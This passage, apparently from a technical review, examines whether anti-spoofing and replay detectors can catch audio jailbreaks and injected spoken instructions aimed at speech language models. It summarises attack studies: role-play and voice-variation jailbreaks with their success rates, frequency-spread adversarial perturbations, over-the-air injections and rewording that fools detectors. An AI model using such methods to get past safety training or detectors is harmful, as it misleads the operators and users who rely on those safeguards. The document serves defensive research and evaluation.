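AT-ADD, the other challenge, restricted the training data. Teams in its speech track could train on fake speech from only 20 generators, and their detectors then faced 27 unfamiliar sources of fake speech, two of them replayed. The organisers scored systems by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for genuine and fake speech. Each F1 score combines how often the detector is right when it assigns that label with the share of that class it finds. *AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best baseline scored 99.70% on development data from the familiar generators and 76.73% on the evaluation set. The winning team reached 90.71%.

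A second AT-ADD track included speech, singing, music and environmental sound. The best baseline scored 96% on singing but only 67% on environmental sound. These results matter for voice agents whose users upload music or video clips, because sounds other than speech can also carry an attack. The winning system, which sent each type of audio to a specialised detector, scored 96.10% overall.

### Shortcuts

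One reason for these failures is that detectors learn shortcuts, cues that separate genuine from fake speech in the training data but have no necessary link to synthesis. Examples include the uneven silences in older ASVspoof databases and high frequencies. In *I Can Hear You*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) filtered out low frequencies and tested a leading detector, RawNet3, on the remaining sound. Its performance on genuine speech dropped markedly only once the filter removed everything below 4,000 Hz, and on fake speech only at 6,000 Hz. Traditional telephone lines carry roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz, so much of the evidence this detector uses would be missing from such a call.

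Pretrained front ends seem to reduce this problem. Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025), in *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, cite earlier work in which such detectors relied mainly on the band from 100 to 2,400 Hz, the core range of speech. They can still depend on incidental cues, however, as Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*

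Staněk and colleagues compared three detectors that share the same WavLM front end and have EERs of 4% to 5% on ASVspoof 5. For each of 100 recordings, they computed which moments contributed most to the score, and three researchers listened to those moments and described them. The detector with an AASIST classifier relied largely on pauses and background sound, often treating unusually clean silence as a sign of synthesis. The CA-MHFA detector responded to brief flaws inside words, such as an unnatural "s", and the SLS detector responded to word boundaries and missing frequency bands. All three tended to treat natural breathing as evidence of a live speaker.

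To check whether these cues drove the decisions, the researchers blended the detectors' internal features for silent stretches with the average features of genuine silence. At its original threshold, the AASIST-based detector then accepted 99.99% of the fakes, up from 4%. SLS accepted 47%, while CA-MHFA's result barely changed. This is a diagnostic test, not a practical attack, because a real attacker could not edit internal features directly. But it shows that detectors with almost the same EER can have very different weaknesses.

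### Compression and transmission

The ASVspoof 5 results did not show how much of the difficulty with codecs came from rejecting genuine speech, but Lopez and colleagues answered this for one model. Its EER was 0.28% on ASVspoof 2019 and 19.26% on ASVspoof 5, yet it caught nearly every attack in the newer set. The higher error rate came almost entirely from genuine recordings that had gone through a codec, which the model rejected as fake.

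Staněk and colleagues likewise found that most of the errors their three detectors made with high confidence involved heavy compression. The detectors often gave heavily compressed genuine speech a high spoofing score. Evening out the loudness of recordings, as audio software routinely does, also raised false rejections from 4–5% to 8–12%.

Training can correct much of this. A model that Lopez and colleagues trained on ASVspoof 5 alone had an EER of 7.68%. Adding noise, room echo and simulated distortion to the training recordings cut it to 3.57%. Adding Encodec alone, the hardest codec in the test, made almost no difference, so developers cannot rely on adding a troublesome codec to the training data to eliminate the errors.

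### Unfamiliar generators

A detector's performance on new synthesisers depends heavily on which ones it has seen. Singh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Attacks Are Learned Equally in Speech Deepfake Detection*, trained detectors on ASVspoof 2019, leaving out two of its four text-to-speech systems at a time. The evaluation attacks were all unseen, even with the full training set. A detector with an XLSR front end had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.56% when trained on the full set. Without systems A1 and A4, its EER rose to 17.81%. With at least one of the two included, its EER was at most 1.52%.

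All of these comparisons used the same number of training attacks, so the number alone does not determine how well a detector copes with new ones. Some synthesisers evidently leave traces that are more useful for recognising others, and a developer may not know in advance which ones. Singh and colleagues trained the detector on the less influential attacks first. This roughly halved the EER on ASVspoof 2021, from 3.04% to 1.48%, but reduced it only from 25.43% to 21.04% on ASVspoof 5.

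In AT-ADD, too, the failures were concentrated in a few types of attack. The five best teams caught on average only 73% of the speech made with BigVGAN, a vocoder absent from the training data, and individual teams ranged from 63% to 86%. Replayed fake speech was the next hardest to catch, at 83% and 87% for the two sources. Operators whose attackers used BigVGAN would miss far more attacks than they would expect from the overall score.

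### Wording

The choice of words can change a detector's verdict on synthetic speech. In *What You Read Isn't What You Hear*, Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2025) reworded sentences while roughly preserving their meaning, and kept the synthesiser and voice the same. They used the detectors' responses to choose among alternative wordings. For several combinations of open-source detector and voice, more than 60% of attempts changed a correct "fake" verdict to "genuine".

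Their headline figure is that one commercial detector's accuracy on synthetic speech fell from 100% to 32% after the speech was altered. In the detailed results, accuracy for the voice system with the 32% result started at 95%, in a test of 100 recordings. A second commercial detector still caught at least 96% of the altered speech, but it also tended to label genuine speech as fake, so a service that relied on its apparent robustness would turn away many harmless callers.

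The training data may partly explain this. In ASVspoof 2019, spoofed recordings contain longer and less predictable sentences on average than genuine ones, so detectors may have learned to associate certain kinds of text with synthesis. Different words also contain different sounds, and synthesisers produce some sounds better than others. This is a problem for voice agents because the wording of a request is the part its sender can change most easily.

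### A misplaced threshold or lost evidence

Poor accuracy on new data can come from poor calibration or from scores that no longer separate genuine from fake speech. The XLSR detector tested by Li and colleagues shows both. On In-the-Wild, its EER was 7.25% but its accuracy was 56% at the threshold in use, and a better threshold would remove most of those errors. On ML-ITW, its EER was 49.4%, so no threshold would have separated genuine from fake speech well. Its accuracy there was 27%, about what it would get by calling every clip fake, since 26% of them are. The same design trained on ASVspoof 5 had an accuracy of 75%, but mostly because it called nearly everything genuine, so it too had learned little that applied to the new recordings.

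Staněk and colleagues' experiment with silence shows a misplaced threshold even more clearly. The AASIST-based detector accepted almost every fake, but its EER rose only from 4.06% to 5.08% because the scores had all moved towards "genuine" while largely keeping their order.

A shifted threshold is easier to fix. Lopez and colleagues found that about 1,000 recordings from the new source were sometimes enough to recalibrate a model. A service could easily collect harmless audio from its users and use it to set a threshold that limits false rejections. But it would have far fewer examples of attacks, so it could not be sure how many would pass at that threshold. If the evidence itself is missing, the developer needs a different detector or different training data.

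### How much better training helps

Detectors do better on unfamiliar speech and attacks when developers use large pretrained models and broader training data. Off-the-shelf detectors were often trained on a single studio corpus with synthesisers that are now old, and their results suggest that they detect features of particular datasets more than signs of synthesis.

Lopez and colleagues trained one model on ASVspoof 2019 and the output of 28 public vocoders, with a second model trained on ASVspoof 5 as its teacher. The first model had an EER of 3.19% on In-the-Wild and 4.48% on ASVspoof 5, without the large ensembles common in the challenges. Increasing XLSR from 300 million to a billion parameters also helped, cutting the In-the-Wild EER from 13.42% to 4.78% when ASVspoof 2019 was the only training data. Zhang and colleagues report that training on their own collection of 1.3 million recordings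 improved a detector's performance by 33% on unseen fake speech from commercial products and social media. The best teams in RADAR had about an eighth of the baseline's error rate.

These gains are real, but some of the figures are slightly optimistic because Lopez and colleagues chose their final model by comparing results on the same test sets they report. Adding training data does not reliably help either. When they added the full ASVspoof 5 training set, the In-the-Wild EER rose to 8.52%. Wang and colleagues tried seven combinations of ASVspoof training sets on fourteen test sets. The combination with the lowest average error had an EER of 2.0% on In-the-Wild and 25.9% on Codecfake, a dataset of speech made with neural codecs.

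A developer who knows which languages, channels and generators a detector will have to handle can therefore expect single-digit error rates. Detectors still perform poorly in conditions the developer hasn't prepared for.

### Why an optimised perturbation is a different problem

New speech generators have a lot in common with old ones. They all have to produce an entire voice, and many use similar vocoders. This is why a detector trained on 28 vocoders can recognise the output of synthesisers it wasn't trained on, and why more varied training data usually helps.

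Adversarial perturbations have much less in common with one another, because their form depends on the target model's parameters and sometimes on the specific audio clip that carries them. A developer could train a detector on many examples and still not cover attacks on a new target model.

RADAR and AT-ADD, like ASVspoof 5, include no genuine recordings with adversarial perturbations. Both still label real speech "genuine" after compression, resampling or other processing, so detectors score better if they ignore such changes.

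Detectors can also make more errors on speech chosen to fool them than on speech that simply differs from their training data. Most developers build speech generators to sound natural, without a particular detector in mind, so a detector's error rate on their output is an average over recordings that nobody selected to cause errors. In Nguyen and colleagues' preliminary test, replacing one random word with a synonym made an open-source detector misclassify at most 5.7% of recordings. When they used the same detector's responses to search for replacements, between 20% and 82% of attempts succeeded, depending on the voice. Some of the gap arose because the search could change more than one word, but the search also kept the replacements that worked.

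A small perturbation leaves most of a genuine recording unchanged, so it would preserve the breaths, room noise and natural transitions between words that Staněk and colleagues' detectors used as signs of a live speaker. The cross-dataset results are therefore a reasonable guide to attacks spoken in a synthetic voice, but not to perturbed recordings of real people.

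## Would an anti-spoofing detector notice audio built to attack a speech language model?

A countermeasure classifies a recording by where the voice came from, not by what the audio does to a model, so there are four kinds of recording to consider. The table shows how a hypothetical countermeasure that makes no errors at its own task would classify each one.

| | Harmless | Attack |
|---|---|---|
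| Human voice | Accepts it (right) | Accepts it (wrong) |
| Synthetic voice | Rejects it (wrong) | Rejects it (right) |

Better anti-spoofing would not fix the two wrong cells.

Besides people who use speech devices, harmless synthetic callers include other companies' agents. For example, a customer's agent may call a restaurant's booking agent. Users also upload dubbed videos and clips with synthetic narration. A bank that deals only with live customers might adopt the lower-left verdict as a policy and reject all of this audio. A general-purpose voice agent that did the same would be refusing service to legitimate users, including some disabled people.

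Attacks in a human voice are easy to make. A user who wants to jailbreak a model can read the prompt aloud. Chen and colleagues study injected instructions hidden in an existing recording, which may well be of real people.

### Which attacks should leave a trace?

Feng and colleagues sort attacks into four types, which make a convenient checklist here. They also tried five attacks on ten open-source speech language models, using 100 harmful requests and black-box access. The models complied 7% of the time when a synthetic voice simply read the requests out.

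Semantic attacks change the words. The attacker may speak a known jailbreak prompt (which succeeded in 18% of attempts), wrap the request in a story or role-play (38%), or bury it among harmless material (17%). When a person reads such a prompt aloud, the speech is genuine, so a detector has no spoofing to find. Nguyen and colleagues showed that wording can shift a detector's score on synthetic speech, but there is no reason to expect harmful wording in particular to push the score towards "spoofed".

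Acoustic attacks keep the request but change the voice's accent, emotion, age, gender or speaking rate, and sometimes the language. This was the most successful type in the test, at 46%, though the attacker had 20 versions of each request and needed only one to work. An angry or accented speaker is still a live speaker. But an attacker who wants 20 versions in different voices will probably synthesise them, as Feng and colleagues did, and a countermeasure might detect that. Because it would be detecting the synthesis, it would treat a harmless request from the same synthesiser the same way.

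Signal attacks come in two forms. One applies ordinary audio processing, such as echo, compression, a change of pitch or background music, and it succeeded 22% of the time, again with 20 tries. This processing leaves many traces, but harmless recordings can contain the same ones, so a detector that reacted to them would also reject those recordings.

The other form is the optimised perturbation, and an anti-spoofing detector's response to it is hard to predict. Malacopula's filters changed AASIST's scores as a side effect, raising them in some cases and lowering them in others.

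Feng and colleagues call attacks on a model's internal representations "embedding-layer attacks". In one, the attacker searches for a sequence of audio tokens that gets past the model's safety training, then synthesises those tokens into sound, which may leave vocoder marks. This is probably the best case for a countermeasure, since the attack itself creates the marks, whatever voice the attacker started from. Other attacks look for a change in the output of the audio encoder. An attacker who could alter that output directly would leave nothing in the recording, but one who can only send audio has to optimise a waveform that produces the same change.

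Feng and colleagues did not test optimised perturbations or embedding-layer attacks, and they did not measure how detectable any of the attack audio was. They recommend that future benchmarks report whether filters can detect such audio. Their results still count against screening by voice source, because storytelling and a change of speaking style worked best, and a human speaker can do both without leaving any trace of spoofing.

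### Where one perturbation lies in the spectrum

If detectors used only low frequencies and perturbations were only in high ones, detectors would probably miss them. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the data to check this for one attack, AdvWave-P, a published white-box jailbreak that spreads a perturbation over the whole recording. They used it against the speech language model Qwen2-Audio with 520 harmful requests. According to an automatic judge, the model complied with 0.8% of the clean recordings and 76.7% of the perturbed ones. A human check of the judge's labels suggests that the second figure is closer to 87%.

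They then removed one frequency band at a time from the perturbation, leaving the speech underneath untouched, and tested the attack again.

| Frequency band (Hz) | Share of the perturbation's energy | Attack success after removing the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–344 | 10% | 24% |
| 382–725 | 9% | 17% |
| 764–1,117 | 7% | 29% |
| 1,162–1,656 | 10% | 14% |
| 1,722–2,455 | 11% | 11% |
| 2,554–3,640 | 15% | 7% |
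| 3,786–5,396 | 15% | 9% |
| 5,613–8,000 | 24% | 5% |

This perturbation is probably spread across the whole spectrum and needs most of it to work. The attack looks concentrated in the top band, but that band is also by far the widest, covering about 30% of the range. Per hertz, the perturbation is nearly three times as strong in the lowest band as in the highest. The ranking of the bands also follows their share of the energy almost exactly. When the researchers divided the spectrum into bands of equal energy, removing any one of them cut the success rate to 16% or less. A narrow band just below 8,000 Hz stood out in a finer division, but they had no matched control and left that result open.

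Detectors rely on different frequency bands. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, filtered bands out of both genuine and spoofed recordings and measured how much this worsened a detector with an XLSR front end. On the ASVspoof 2021 data, one version's detection cost was 0.30 before filtering. It rose to 1.14 without the band from 0 to 2,000 Hz, to 0.40 without 2,000–5,000 Hz, and hardly at all without 5,000–8,000 Hz. Rubio and colleagues infer that the low band carries real traces of synthesis, because removing it hurt every detector they tested, however it was trained. *Amplifying Artifacts with Speech Enhancement in Voice Anti-spoofing* (2025) likewise found low-frequency artefacts more useful than high-frequency ones. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, RawNet3 relied heavily on sound above 4,000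 Hz.

Both kinds of detector use frequencies where this perturbation has substantial energy, since about 47% of its energy lies below 2,500 Hz and about 39% above 3,700 Hz. To trigger a rejection, the perturbation would also have to resemble something the detector has learned to associate with spoofing, and it could just as well push the score toward acceptance.

Pauses are a good example of how that could happen. Rubio and colleagues found that stretches without speech were the main shortcut for detectors trained in the usual way. Adding four seconds of silence to the end of spoofed recordings raised one detector's detection cost on ASVspoof 2019 from 0.004 to about 0.18. A perturbation that covers the whole recording also fills the pauses with faint noise. Some detectors treat unusually clean silence as a sign of synthesis, so on a synthetic carrier this noise might make the voice seem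 more human to them. On a recording of a real room, which is already noisy, it might change little. Nobody seems to have tested either guess.

Plain noise affects detectors too. Rubio and colleagues added white noise to both genuine and spoofed speech and tested a detector trained on the 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data. Its detection cost on the 2019 test set, where lower is better, was 0.006 without noise. It doubled when the noise was 20 decibels below the speech and reached about 0.30 when the noise was only 5 decibels below. So if a detector did react to adversarial audio, noise would be the first explanation to rule out.

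### The trace is there for a detector trained to find it

The frequency audit also shows that a suitable detector can easily detect AdvWave-P's perturbation. Chen, Kim and colleagues compared several simple detectors on 50 recordings using AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless recording. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

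| Detector | Attack against clean speech | Attack against harmless noisy or compressed speech |
|---|---|---|
| Share of energy at high frequencies | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Spectral flatness | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Simple classifier trained on attack examples | 1.00 | 0.999 |

Spectral flatness measures how evenly a sound's energy is spread across frequencies, which is roughly how much it resembles hiss. It separated the attacks from clean speech perfectly, but it did little better than chance when the harmless recordings contained some background noise or had been compressed with MP3 or Opus. Testing it only against clean speech would therefore have overstated how well it detects attacks.

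The trained classifier passed both tests even though it is only a logistic regression on the same kind of spectrogram that Qwen2-Audio takes as input, so the sound must contain the evidence needed to recognise this attack. A countermeasure might also have access to that evidence, but its training does not reward using it.

The classifier's near-perfect scores come from a very narrow test. It learned from examples of the same attack it had to detect, which targeted a single model. All the carriers used one synthetic voice, a preset in OpenAI's text-to-speech service. The perturbations also failed on a second model, LLaMA-Omni, and those built for LLaMA-Omni failed on Qwen2-Audio, so attacks on other models may also differ in the features a classifier relies on.

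### How a synthetic voice can make a detector look good

Researchers usually need hundreds of spoken attack prompts, and text-to-speech is the easiest way to get them. As Feng and colleagues describe, the jailbreak benchmarks JALMBench and AJailBench take text prompts from earlier safety benchmarks and synthesise them into speech. That is sensible for testing whether a speech language model refuses harmful requests. But using the same audio to test an anti-spoofing detector can give misleading results, because the detector can flag a clip for being synthetic and appear to have recognised the attack.

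A hypothetical example shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose a countermeasure rejects 95% of synthetic speech and 5% of human speech, and attacks do not change its scores. Evaluators run it on 1,000 recordings of each kind.

| Recording | Rejected out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Human voice, harmless | 50 |
| Human voice, attack | 50 |
| Synthetic voice, harmless | 950 |
| Synthetic voice, attack | 950 |

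An evaluator who takes attacks from a benchmark with synthetic voices and harmless speech from ordinary recordings of people sees only the top and bottom rows. The detector then seems excellent, stopping 95% of attacks and rejecting only 5% of harmless recordings. With human carriers, it stops 5% of attacks and rejects 5% of harmless recordings, which is no better than choosing at random. Over all four rows, it is right exactly half the time.

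The same detector would also do more harm in use than the favorable test suggests. If one in twenty harmless callers used a synthetic voice, then out of 10,000 harmless calls the detector would block 475 of the 9,500 with natural voices and 475 of the 500 with synthetic ones. The overall false rejection rate would be 9.5% instead of 5%, and nearly everyone who depends on a speech-generating device would be locked out.

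The confound disappears if the harmless recordings come from the same synthesiser as the attacks. Feng and colleagues voiced both their harmful and harmless requests with Qwen3-TTS, a recent open speech generator. An anti-spoofing detector that recognised Qwen3-TTS would reject both sets, which would show that it could not tell attacks from harmless requests.

It might not recognise Qwen3-TTS in the first place, though. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, took AASIST as its developers had released it, with training on ASVspoof 2019 and its original threshold, and ran it on voices cloned by several modern generators. Each comparison used 100 clones and the 100 genuine recordings they imitated. AASIST recognised the older generator XTTS-v2 well, catching 86% to 91% of its clones. Qwen3-TTS was another matter:

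| Genuine recordings | Genuine speech rejected | Qwen3-TTS clones rejected, method 1 | Qwen3-TTS clones rejected, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 19% | 39% | 6% |
| Meetings | 17% | 13% | 1% |
| Acted emotional dialogue | 14% | 10% | 8% |
| Air-traffic radio | 99% | 92% | 87% |

The generator's two voice-cloning methods use either a reference recording with its transcript or only a speaker embedding. In seven of the eight comparisons, AASIST rejected cloned speech less often than real speech. It rejected almost everything on air-traffic radio, which Baroudi and colleagues attribute to the narrow, noisy radio channel.

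So an off-the-shelf detector cannot be relied on to catch even the synthetic attack, in the lower-right cell of the opening table. This is partly because AASIST is a small model trained on data that are now seven years old. The best teams in RADAR did much better on recent generators, and a developer could replace AASIST with a better detector. But that detector would be better at flagging any speech made with Qwen3-TTS, including speech from callers who use it for ordinary purposes.

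### The closest direct test

*Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs a standard countermeasure on speech optimised to attack a speaker verifier rather than a language model. The attacker has no recording of the victim and can only submit audio to the verifier and see the similarity score it returns. With 50 attempts per victim, the attack succeeded up to 91.65% of the time.

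Hwang and colleagues generated the attack speech with a modified version of the synthesiser YourTTS, which they retrained to produce a voice matching any chosen speaker embedding. They compared this speech with speech from the ordinary YourTTS and with genuine speech from VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews. The detector was SSL-AASIST, which joins a pretrained speech model to an AASIST classifier. Its developers had trained it on ASVspoof 2019, and it had an equal error rate of 2.85% on the deepfake portion of ASVspoof 2021. Hwang and colleagues used the threshold from that test.

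| Speech | Rejected as spoofed |
|---|---|
| Genuine (VoxCeleb1) | 8.05% |
| Ordinary YourTTS | 55.90% |
| Attack speech | 12.55% |

The detector already performed poorly on unfamiliar data, missing 44% of the ordinary synthetic speech. It was close to useless on the attack speech, with a rejection rate less than five percentage points above that for real people. The attack optimises the match with the victim's voice and does not try to fool the detector, so its ability to evade detection is a by-product.

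Hwang and colleagues think the retrained vocoder is responsible, because retraining may have altered or removed the marks that detectors look for. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. A further test could run the detector on speech from the same retrained vocoder in voices that nobody had chosen for an attack. If the detector missed that speech just as often, the cause would be the vocoder rather than the attack.

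The result applies only partly to speech language models. The attack speech is entirely synthetic, so the test belongs in the lower-right cell and does not apply to perturbed recordings of real people. Matching a speaker's voice is also a different aim from steering a model's answer. The researchers trained the synthesiser on a few short fixed phrases, whereas the celebrities in the interviews talk freely, and a difference in content alone can change a detector's score. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that a countermeasure will at least catch attacks that go through a synthesiser, because a modest amount of retraining, done for another reason, undid most of that protection.

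### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a standard countermeasure on audio optimised to jailbreak a speech language model, or on audio containing an optimised hidden instruction. The evidence above is all indirect and comes from attacks on other systems, studies of what detectors respond to, or classifiers trained specially to detect adversarial audio.

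This gap would be fairly cheap to close. The detectors are public, and several groups already hold attack audio from published studies, so nobody would need to devise a new attack. The comparison would start from recordings of people speaking, and the detector would score each recording in three versions:

- the clean original;
- the original with random noise that has the same energy as the attack's perturbation;
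- the original with the perturbation from the published attack.

The noise version matters most, and a hurried evaluation would omit it. Without it, a detector that responds only to hiss could be mistaken for one that detects attacks, as spectral flatness was in the frequency audit. Ideally the noise would match the perturbation's spectrum, since white noise of the same total energy would have more energy at high frequencies and less at low ones. Repeating the comparison on synthetic carriers would fill in all four cells of the opening table and show how much of any success is due to the synthesiser.

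The evaluators have to set the threshold on other recordings, for instance at the score where the detector rejects 5% of harmless speech from the service in question. With 500 carriers, a rejection rate of 5% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so even a moderate effect would be clear. Because each carrier appears in all three versions, the evaluators could also measure how far its score moves between versions, which would reveal smaller effects that never push a score across the threshold.

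AASIST takes in about four seconds of audio and, in its usual configuration, cuts off the rest. An attack in a longer recording could fall outside the part the detector receives, so evaluators should score every part of the recording and count false rejections on the same basis. They should also confirm that the attack still works on the language model after any file conversion, because detecting a perturbation that no longer has any effect doesn't show that the detector can catch a working attack.

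If the countermeasure rejected the attacks no more often than the clean originals, it would be of no use against perturbed human speech. If it rejected the attacks and the noisy versions equally often, it would be acting as a noise detector, and a service that used it would turn away people calling from busy streets. A clear gap between the attacks and the noise would be evidence that countermeasures are sensitive to something specific in adversarial audio, and would be worth testing with other target models and detectors. The attacks might even score as more genuine than the originals, as some filtered speech did in ASVspoof 5 under compression, in which case the countermeasure would let through the recordings it was meant to block.

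The first outcome seems the most likely for quiet perturbations on human speech, because they leave the signs of a live speaker largely intact. This prediction is based on indirect evidence, and a few days' work with existing files could overturn it.

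## Can replay detection catch attacks played through a loudspeaker?

An attack that reaches a voice agent through the air has to come out of a loudspeaker, unless the attacker is in the room and talking. Replay detectors, also called liveness detectors, look for traces of that loudspeaker. In principle, it doesn't matter what the words are, how the audio was perturbed, or whether the voice is human or synthetic. A replay detector could therefore reject a perturbed recording of a real person, which a detector of synthetic speech would probably accept. *Sok* (Xu, Wu et al., 2024), a survey of attacks on voice-controlled devices, counts liveness detection among the defences meant to protect the whole system rather than only stop one kind of attack.

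Attacks played through the air work on speech language models. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) tested adversarial audio on eight of them from one, two and three metres away. Success varied by model and fell with distance. On Qwen-Audio, over-the-air success was 70%, 88% and 100% in three attack settings. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks in which a third party plays an instruction while the user is speaking. With black-box access, these attacks made Gemini 3 Pro follow the injected instruction 69% of the time on average in a sandboxed test, and some also worked on a commercial AI smartphone.

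### What a loudspeaker changes

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) found in *When the Differences in Frequency Domain are Compensated* that the loudspeaker alters replayed speech far more than the earlier recording and digital conversion do. This is encouraging for replay detection because adversarial audio made on a computer may never have passed through an attacker's microphone, but it still has to pass through the loudspeaker.

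The output of small loudspeakers typically falls off below about 500 Hz. Their enclosures also resonate faintly at 20 to 60 Hz, which is below the range of the human voice. A detector measures these effects by adding up the energy at each frequency over the whole recording. In one example from *Void* (Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues, 2020), about 70% of a live voice's power lay below 1,000 Hz. When a smartphone played the speech, the same share was spread over frequencies up to about 4,000 Hz. Better loudspeakers come much closer to the live pattern, so the detector also has to use finer details, such as the number and position of sharp peaks at low frequencies.

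Another cue is pop noise, the low-frequency thump produced when the puff of air from a "p" or "b" strikes a nearby microphone. According to *Pop Goes the Verifier* (2026), early detectors measured low-frequency energy, and later ones also checked whether the pops matched the speech sounds. Playback makes pops weaker and less consistent but does not remove them. The paper also warns that a model may learn to classify any pop-like pattern as live speech. Since the puff fades within a short distance, this cue suits a phone held near the mouth better than a smart speaker across the room.

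A detector with several microphones can also measure the sound field. A mouth and a loudspeaker differ in size and shape, so they send each frequency out in different directions. Microphones a few centimetres apart therefore pick up slightly different versions of the sound, and the detector compares their loudness and timing. Replayed speech also differs from live speech because it has passed through room acoustics twice, first when the attacker recorded it and again on playback. *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection* (2025) models this double echo. Adversarial audio made from a clean or synthetic recording may lack the first set of echoes, so a detector that relied on the double echo could miss it.

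### Void

Void, published in August 2020, is an early example of a replay detector tested on more than ordinary replays. It uses one microphone and reduces a recording to 97 numbers, most of which describe how its power is spread across frequencies. A small classifier then labels the recording as live or replayed. The whole process took 35 milliseconds and used about two megabytes of memory on the researchers' server.

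Void had an EER of 0.3% on Ahmed and colleagues' own recordings, which came from 120 people and 15 playback devices, and 11.6% on the ASVspoof 2017 replay data. The first figure overstates Void's accuracy because Ahmed and colleagues split their recordings at random, so the same people and loudspeakers could appear in both training and test data.

They then tried other attacks, all recorded by a microphone after playback.

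| Attack | Recordings | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden commands | 1,250 | 99.7% |
| Inaudible commands | 311 | 100% |
| Synthetic speech | 15,446 | 90.2% |
| Ordinary replays while two people chatted nearby | 3,600 | 98.2% |

Hidden commands are recordings distorted so that people cannot understand them but a speech recogniser can. Inaudible commands travel as ultrasound, which imperfections in the microphone turn back into speech. The test used the 311 that an Amazon Echo Dot had recognised, out of 347 tried.

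These results support the idea that one replay detector can catch very different attacks, but the test had limits. Mangling a command makes it more like noise, whose power is spread across frequencies much like that of sound from a cheap loudspeaker. Void may therefore have reacted partly to the mangling, and a quiet perturbation would leave it less to detect. The researchers made the hidden commands from recordings that were also in the training set. They also used all their live recordings for training, so the test did not measure how often Void wrongly rejects live speech. The attacks targeted speech recognisers in voice assistants, not speech language models.

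Loudspeaker quality also affected detection. Void caught at least 98.6% of replays from each standalone loudspeaker in its makers' own dataset, but only 81.1% from one studio monitor in the ASVspoof data. Void's makers also trained it on men's voices played through one loudspeaker and tested it on women's voices played through two others. It caught 82.1% of those replays, but its EER was only 4.8%, so a poorly placed threshold probably explains much of the shortfall.

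In November 2020, Wang, Cao and colleagues showed that attackers can defeat replay detectors that rely on frequency content by compensating for the loudspeaker's distortion. For *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2022), Meng, Li and colleagues rebuilt Void and tested it on part of ReMASC, a public collection of live and replayed commands recorded indoors, outdoors and in a moving car. Void's accuracy was 84.4%. Replays make up 83% of ReMASC as a whole, so unless the part they used was more balanced, Void did little better than a detector that labels everything a replay.

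### Detectors with several microphones

Meng and colleagues' own system, ArrayID, uses the ring of microphones found in many smart speakers. For each frequency band, it measures how much the sound level varies across the microphones. As a person moves, their distance to each microphone changes, but in a ring of more than four microphones the spread of those distances stays almost constant. The variation in level should therefore depend mainly on what produced the sound. ArrayID combines this "array fingerprint" with ordinary frequency features and passes them to a small neural network.

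In a test with 20 people and 14 playback devices, ArrayID wrongly accepted 13 of 22,539 replays and wrongly rejected 40 of 10,241 live commands. Meng and colleagues also ran 100 trials with hidden commands and 100 with adversarial audio aimed at a speaker verifier, and ArrayID detected all 200. These are among the most relevant results available, although zero misses in 100 trials is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. ArrayID also detected 93% to 100% of replays that compensated for the loudspeaker, depending on the device.

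The researchers trained and tested ArrayID on speech from the same 20 people. When they left each person out of training in turn, overall accuracy fell from 99.8% to 93.0%, and accuracy for one person fell to 74.5%. White noise at 65 decibels, roughly the level of a lively conversation, cut overall accuracy to 86.3%.

*Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection using an Adaptive Learnable Beamformer* (Neri and Virtanen, 2025) describes M-ALRAD, a newer detector that learns from data how to compare microphones. It examines the first second of a recording. One neural network sets each microphone's weight at each moment and frequency, then sums the weighted signals. A second network classifies the result as live or replayed. Training the two together is important because conventional ways of combining microphones are designed to suppress noise, and may remove the traces of a loudspeaker along with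 it.

The table shows M-ALRAD's EER on the four ReMASC devices, next to a version that received copies of a single microphone's signal.

| Microphones in the device | EER with one signal | EER with all signals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 10.0% |
| 6 | 19.5% | 10.4% |
| 7 | 21.7% | 14.2% |

The devices differ in more than their number of microphones, so the rows are not directly comparable. Within each row, the extra microphones made little difference on the two smaller devices but a large difference on the two bigger ones.

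### Unfamiliar rooms and devices

The training data for that table included all four ReMASC environments. When Neri and Virtanen left the test environment out of training, the EER was 13.8% outdoors, 15.1% and 20.3% in two indoor spaces, and 24.2% in the car. At those thresholds, the detector would refuse between one in seven and one in four live commands. Earlier detectors were far worse, and most performed at about chance level in the car.

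A simpler approach did not solve the problem. Neri and Virtanen (2026), in *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps*, gave a network with about 6,000 parameters a map of how much sound arrived from each direction. Its EER was 10% to 22% on the four devices but rose to 27% to 43% in unfamiliar environments, because the map also depends on the room's shape and echoes.

Changing the device can hurt detection just as much. In *Impact of Microphone Array Mismatches to Learning-based Replay Speech Detection* (Neri and Virtanen, 2025), M-ALRAD often did no better than chance when tested on a different array in the same room. After training on ten minutes of recordings from the new array, it matched a detector trained on that array from the start. A manufacturer can easily record that much for each model it sells, but it cannot record in every room where customers use the device.

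Replayed speech is hard to detect in large part because live speech recorded from across a room also has echo and background noise, as the replay track of *ASVspoof 2021* found. That track used real recordings from nine rooms, after detectors in the previous edition had generally done worse on real replays than on simulated ones. *ASVspoof 2019* (2021) found that background noise had the largest influence on the results in the three rooms of the earlier test.

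Distance seems less of a problem, at least within a room. Void's EER stayed below 1% at 15, 130 and 260 centimetres, which covers most of the range over which *AudioJailbreak* attacked speech language models. Ahmed and colleagues did not test longer distances because an attacker would have to play the command loudly enough for people to notice. That reasoning is weaker for adversarial audio that sounds like a song or an ordinary conversation, because people who noticed it would not find it suspicious.

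### Ordinary countermeasures do not detect playback

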